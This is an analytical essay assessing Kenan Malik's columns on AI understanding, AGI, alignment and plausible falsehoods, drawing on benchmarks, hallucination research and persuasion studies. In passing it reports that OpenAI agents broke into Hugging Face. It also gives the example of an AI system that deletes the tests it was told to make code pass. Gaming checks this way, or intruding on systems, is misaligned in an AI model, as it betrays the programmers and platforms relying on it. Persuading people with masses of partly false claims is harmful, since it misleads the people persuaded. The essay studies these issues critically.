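The answers were hard to guess and, as far as the team knew, not publicly available, so fluency cannot explain the score. But Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which applies known techniques to new cases. They ran the full test only once for each system, and they could not rule out a leak because some of the experts had used AI tools on their own problems. They also graded only final answers, and a correct answer can hide a weak argument. In *PHYRD* (2026), a collection of 106 physics problems that includes derivations, the remaining failures involved missing arguments as well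 as algebra.

The only problem in TheoPhysEval that no system solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Newton faced roughly the same task with Kepler's ellipses, which suggests a link to the planetary experiments. The result is weak evidence, though, because the solution also depends on a slightly playful reading of the question.

Mathematics provides a stricter test. Chandra and colleagues cite several open problems that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and OpenAI's proof of September 2026 shows that a solution can break down in finite time. OpenAI also released a formal version that a computer can check line by line, and text that merely sounds like a proof would fail that check. Malik could reply that symbol manipulation is naturally suited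 to mathematics, and that he was talking about the real world. That is a reasonable reply about proofs, but it doesn't address the example of the fluid on the plate.

The models' weaknesses now lie more in deciding what to do. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are bad at switching from a problem that is too hard to an easier one that is just as interesting, and when asked to invent problems they dwell on details that physicists find dull. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

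These failures look more like failures of judgment than of reckoning, to use the distinction that Malik borrowed from Brian Cantwell Smith in 2020. He would have done better to develop that distinction in 2023 than to deny almost entirely that language models understand. Calling the leading models' competence "negligible" is plainly wrong in 2026 and was probably too strong in 2023, when "patchy" would have covered the mistakes he had listed.

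These results do not settle whether a model grasps meaning. Searle stipulated that the answers from his Chinese Room were as good as a native speaker's, so anyone who accepts his argument can accept every score reported here and still deny that the model understands. The board inside the Othello model is a pattern of numbers that changes to match the game, and whether that pattern means anything to the model is still an open question. The experiments do count against the claim by Bender and colleagues that language models have no model of the world.

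### Malik's conclusions about AGI and extinction

Malik uses the claim to support larger conclusions, including that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a long way off. In November 2023 he quoted Grady Booch, chief scientist for software engineering at IBM, who said that "AGI will not happen" even "in the lifetime of your children's children". Current forecasts are much earlier. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. The researcher Ege Erdil, who is more doubtful about rapid progress, gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November. Hassabis has a commercial interest and both men may be wrong, but even Erdil's date is well within the lifetime of most of Malik's readers.

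Some of the disagreement may be about words. In June 2023 Malik defined AGI as machines able to "understand or learn" any intellectual task that a person can. In November he required only that a machine accomplish such tasks. If understanding means grasping meaning, a machine could accomplish all of them and still not satisfy the June definition.

In his March 2024 column, Malik wrote that the models have negligible understanding and "are not about to extinguish humanity". He was right about the models available at the time. But he had also dismissed "fantasy fears of extinction" more generally, and a lack of understanding is reassuring only if it means a lack of competence. A program that breaks into a bank's computers has to predict how the bank's software will behave, but it does not need to care about money or know what a bank is for, and its ignorance does not protect the bank's customers.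 If Malik is right that meaning is irrelevant to a computer, that might even be a reason to worry, since the machine would have no sense that it was doing harm.

It does not follow that extinction is likely, and Malik is entitled to ask for evidence. But he relies heavily on the motives of the people who are worried. After Hassabis, Sam Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warned of extinction in May 2023, he asked why people who believed this kept building the technology, and suggested that boasting about its power was good for egos and profits. That question is fair to put to Altman, but less apt for Bengio, a university professor, or Hinton, who had left Google earlier that month.

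In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Malik would probably say that people built and deployed those agents. This is an inference from his June 2023 column, where he discussed a false facial recognition match and insisted that "There is no machine without a human". It is a good answer to who is responsible, but it doesn't address how much damage such agents can do or whether their makers can control them.

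### Whose values, and who decides

Malik also objects to "alignment", the attempt to make AI follow human values and intentions. He asks who defines those values and what happens when they clash, as when some people put free speech or privacy first and others want protection from harm online. Engineers can't settle these questions by improving a program. He also says that algorithms are biased "precisely because they are aligned to human values", since they learn from a world full of discrimination. Here he confuses what people have done with what they want. A recruitment program may copy a firm's past prejudices even though the firm is trying to get rid of them.

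Alignment can also fail when nobody disagrees about values, and asking whose values the system should follow doesn't help in those cases. For example, if a programmer tells an AI system to correct some code until it passes its tests, and the system deletes the tests, it has not done what the programmer intended.

Malik's argument about corporate power is better, and it does not depend on the machines being weak. He takes his example from *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel, in which an enlightened elite imposes a world government after an atomic war and King Egbert says, "The governed will show their consent by silence." Malik gives the name "Egbert manoeuvre" to the insistence that a technology is so dangerous that a select few must control it, out of reach of democratic pressure.

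Malik accuses OpenAI of something similar. The company kept the workings of ChatGPT secret, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, defended this by pointing to the harm that malicious people might do with them. In an old email that OpenAI published in March 2024, Sutskever told Elon Musk that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup". Malik concludes that fear had become a cover for avoiding scrutiny. The email is better evidence of the secrecy than of that motive, because in the same private message Sutskever worried that publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI. But such a fear can shield a company from scrutiny even if it is sincere.

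The case for public control gets stronger if the machines are capable, since a company gains more power from a system that can do a physicist's calculations for $3 than from one that can only produce plausible essays. Malik rested so much on "negligible understanding" that he gave his readers a reason to discard the political argument as the models improved. Without that claim, he would face the harder question of who outside the company should see information that may be worth keeping from the public, such as how to get round a dangerous system's safeguards.

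## Mistaking plausible text for true text

Malik's warning about plausible text would also hold for stronger machines. Users soon learn to check a program that gets half its answers wrong, but they may stop checking one that gets only one in fifty wrong. In December 2022 Malik reasoned roughly as follows. ChatGPT's fluent text looks reliable even when it is wrong. People know that other people can be devious or mistaken, and allow for it. But they tend to see machines as "objective and unbiased" (or as potentially evil, if sentient), and often forget that a machine can be "just plain wrong". So they miss errors from a machine that they might have questioned in a person.

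Malik's main example is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Its moderators banned answers written by ChatGPT within a week of the program's release. Malik quotes their explanation that the answers were often incorrect but "typically look like they might be good". He leaves out the rest of the sentence, which continues "and the answers are very easy to produce" in the copy kept by the AI Incident Database. The moderators added that thousands of these answers had been posted, many by people who had not checked them, and that an expert often had to read an answer closely to see what was wrong.

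The missing half changes the example somewhat, because experts did notice errors on Stack Overflow, but there were too many answers for the volunteers to check. Plausible mistakes were already a nuisance on such sites, and ChatGPT made them easier to produce without making them easier to find. The moderators called their ban temporary, but Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) still forbids all use of generative AI in posts, even to reword an answer a person wrote.

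Direct evidence also supports Malik's first step. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir and colleagues (2024) put 517 questions from the site to ChatGPT and found incorrect information in 52 per cent of its answers. They showed some of the answers to a dozen programmers, who overlooked the misinformation 39 per cent of the time. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one in 35 per cent of cases, partly because it was thorough and well phrased.

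### Who can spot the errors

The claim that "only humans can detect" the bullshit appears in the Observer's headline but not in Malik's column. It is wrong, because people often miss bullshit and machines sometimes detect it.

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could tell if a short passage was written by a person or a machine. When the machine was GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's model, untrained readers did no better than chance. Practice helps a great deal. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) recruited five people who often used chatbots for writing, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Early software for detecting machine-written text was less reliable. In 2023 Stack Overflow told its moderators to stop using it because of what a company statement, quoted by CodeProject, called "an alarmingly high rate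 of false positives".

But a reader who recognises that ChatGPT wrote an answer may still not know whether it is true. Software can sometimes check this better than a person can. When a computer checks a formal proof, such as OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes equations, the result doesn't depend on how well the proof reads. Programmers similarly run automatic tests on code, though these catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Neither method can check the claim that crushed glass is good for you, and even with a proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

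### Bullshit

Malik did not define bullshit, but the usual definition comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished it from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter says whatever serves his purpose without caring whether it is true. Frankfurt called this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit.

The Irish columnist Fintan O'Toole quoted that phrase in 2023 when he applied the idea to chatbots in *I may well write rubbish, but I don't write 'bullshit'*. Like Malik, he had asked ChatGPT to imitate him. It produced a column on immigration which concluded that the answer "lies somewhere in between". He objected less to this being false than to nothing being at stake in it, since he has opinions and values and the program has none. He accepted that chatbots might become more accurate but insisted that "they can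 never cease to be phony".

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made the case at greater length in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the program is trying to perceive the world and failing. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and that whether it produces the hard kind depends on whether it can have intentions.

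"Lack of concern for truth", however, can mean either not caring about the truth or saying things that don't depend on it. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, but nobody calls it a bullshitter, because its reading depends on the temperature. Frankfurt's bullshitter lacks concern for the truth in both senses, and ChatGPT in 2022 fitted that description fairly well. A model since trained on problems with checkable answers may care no more about the truth, but whether it gives a particular answer depends much more on whether that answer is correct. This wouldn't change O'Toole's mind, because he objects to the absence of a person behind the words, but it matters to a reader deciding whether to believe the answer.

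In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, the philosopher Andrew Routledge rejects the label and calls for memorable concepts aimed at particular kinds of bad output or use instead of "blanket moral judgements". That seems sensible, because an invented date of birth, a myth copied from the training text and a miscounted letter are all false but have different causes and need different remedies.

### Why language models guess

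In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the cause is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate text. Spelling has patterns, so a model can learn to spell words correctly, but a person's name gives no clue to their birthday. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, then by a standard statistical estimate there is also a roughly 20 per cent chance that the next birthday to come up will be one the text never gave. The model can produce a plausible date but has no information about the correct one, so Kalai and colleagues expect it to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

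They reach a more general result by turning the model into a judge. Show it a mixture of statements, half true and half false, and count a statement as "judged true" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then, leaving out some terms that are usually small,

rate of errors when writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors when judging

If the model can only guess at random whether a birthday is genuine, it will misclassify birthdays half the time, and nearly every birthday it writes will be false.

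None of this depends on predicting one word at a time, which Kalai and colleagues point out is also how people talk, or on whether the model grasps meaning. Malik thought that machines go wrong partly because "they are not grounded in the world in the way humans are". Kalai and colleagues offer a more ordinary explanation for mistakes on a question much like his about beef and compressed air. They suggest that a model may wrongly answer whether a pound of lead is heavier than a pound of feathers because such questions are rare in its training text.

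Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. If a correct answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score nothing, a model with probability p of being right can expect p points from guessing and none from honesty. So it should always guess. Of ten prominent tests that the team examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The expected score from answering is then

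p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9 a mistake costs nine points, and a model that is 80 per cent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, so it does better to decline.

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same complaint about scoring when it launched AA-Omniscience, a test that then had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The current version, described on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) page, includes this "hallucination rate":

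wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The latest rates for leading models differ greatly. The two GPT figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

The 59 per cent in the last line is the share of wrong answers among the questions GPT-6.2 Astra did not get right, not among all its answers. Astra has the second-highest share of correct answers of all the models. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, while another gets 20 right and 16 wrong and declines 64. The first has a rate of 50 per cent and the second only 20 per cent, although the second gave more wrong answers.

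Other measures give quite different numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own figure for the previous Astra model's hallucination rate changed from 4.2 to 2 per cent within hours of the model's release in September. OpenAI attributed the change to fixes. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model's rate at 51 per cent.

Even so, Malik's explanation doesn't explain the gap between 4 and 59 per cent. On his account all four models equally lack a grasp of meaning, so that can't be why one guesses so much more than another. The gap more likely comes from how their makers trained them. Incentives are also changing slightly, since Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 5 per cent of its overall ranking on not hallucinating, though accuracy on the same questions still counts for twice as much.

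### Trust and persuasion

Whether a wrong answer does harm depends on who believes it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. People's estimates were too high. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

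O'Toole had wondered how ChatGPT differed from a skilled college debater. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference in persuasiveness between AI systems and elite debaters. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters.

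The advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05).

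In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. After a median of ten months, the shift in political opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. The subjects were also paid volunteers, and few people will spend a quarter of an hour discussing policy with a stranger's chatbot unpaid.

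These findings support the first and last steps of Malik's argument, that fluent text persuades and that falsehoods go unnoticed. They give less support to the middle step, that people become less wary because they think machines are objective. After Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was human made no clear difference. Other research on the middle step is mixed. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistakes. The second result offers little reassurance about chatbots, because their mistakes are not easy to see.

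### Where Malik puts the blame

In *Fantasy Fears and Real Issues*, written six months before he wrote about ChatGPT, Malik (2022) discussed Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Lemoine published conversations in which LaMDA said it was. When he asked what gave it joy, it mentioned spending time with friends and family. Malik observed that this makes perfect sense to people, who do enjoy such things, but asked when LaMDA had ever spent time with family. The answer is a good example of plausible text because it would be true of most people who might give it.

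Malik argued that people are so desperate for meaning that they "impute minds to things", much as the ancients saw spirits in the wind and sea. Lemoine is weak evidence for a general tendency, since he said his view rested on his religious beliefs, and Google rejected it. Malik's explanation is also hard to reconcile with the one he gave in December, because if people are wary of other people, anyone who mistakes a chatbot for a person should trust it less. Perhaps users do both, confiding in the program as if it were a friend and consulting it as if it were an encyclopaedia.

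In both columns Malik locates the weakness in the reader. In June 2023 he turned to institutions, using the case of Randal Quran Reid, who was jailed over a false facial recognition match. Police in Georgia had arrested Reid in November 2022 on warrants from Louisiana, a state he had never visited, for thefts in New Orleans. The match was the only evidence, and his family had to pay for lawyers in two states. Malik called the habit of blaming technology for such things "moral outsourcing", a term he took from the social scientist Rumman Chowdhury. He held responsible those who created and trained the software, those who deployed it, those who accepted the match without question, those who obtained the warrant, and those who ignored Reid's protests.

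The case is about an image, but the warrants also contained plausible text. They attributed the identification to "a credible source" and didn't mention the software. A person wrote that phrase, and it made a computer's guess look like the word of a witness. The omission also complicates Malik's idea that people see machines as objective. If the police had expected everyone to trust the software, they would have had little reason to leave it out.

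In his August 2025 column, Malik blames the culture at large. He opens with a 1940 survey of working-class children who read *Jane Eyre* and *Gulliver's Travels* in their own time, though most would leave school at 14. He also describes a Nottinghamshire miner so absorbed in a poem by Oliver Goldsmith that he let tubs of coal crash. The rest of the argument is preserved in a garbled rewording, Patraic's *The prosperous AI where education has been devalued*. Malik thinks critics who worry that AI is ruining students' ability to read and think have things largely the wrong way round. In his view, a culture that already treated knowledge as a means to an end made it easy to use AI in place of thought. A student who sees an essay only as a requirement for a degree, and a degree only as a requirement for a job, has little reason not to let a chatbot write the essay.

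Malik had developed most of this argument before ChatGPT existed. In July 2022, *The Ends of Education* (Malik, 2022) contrasted two official reports on British universities. The Robbins report of 1963 called the search for truth "an essential function" of higher education, while the Browne report of 2010 said higher education mattered because it led to "higher wages and better job satisfaction" and to economic growth. Malik blamed the change on the market, on treating students as consumers and on "an instrumental attitude to knowledge".

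This may explain why some students hand in work they haven't thought about, but British policy can't be the only reason. In a 2023 survey of more than 6,300 students in Germany, where most public universities charge no tuition fees, von Garrel and Mayer found that almost two-thirds had used AI tools for their studies. British policy also doesn't explain why anyone believes a false answer, since a student who cheats only needs to hope that the examiner will believe the essay. A miner reading Darwin underground for love of learning would probably have been more inclined to check a chatbot's answers, but no better able to.

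Malik also pays too little attention to how chatbots are designed. People trust them partly because companies have made them easy to trust. Developers trained them to please raters and chased scores on tests that reward guessing. The spread of hallucination rates suggests that developers could have chosen otherwise. Steyvers and colleagues reduced misplaced confidence just by changing the wording of answers. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences can't filter out false claims, accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the systems.

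Malik can accept nearly all of this. Design is a human decision, and his list in the Reid case begins with the people who created the software. In the LaMDA column he demanded that technology companies and state institutions be more transparent about how they use AI for surveillance and control. But he tends to contrast "AI" with "humans" and tell his readers to look at the humans, which wrongly groups the machine's design with the AI. A list for ChatGPT like the one he made for Reid, which he never drew up, would have to include whoever decided that a guess should score at least as well as "I don't know".
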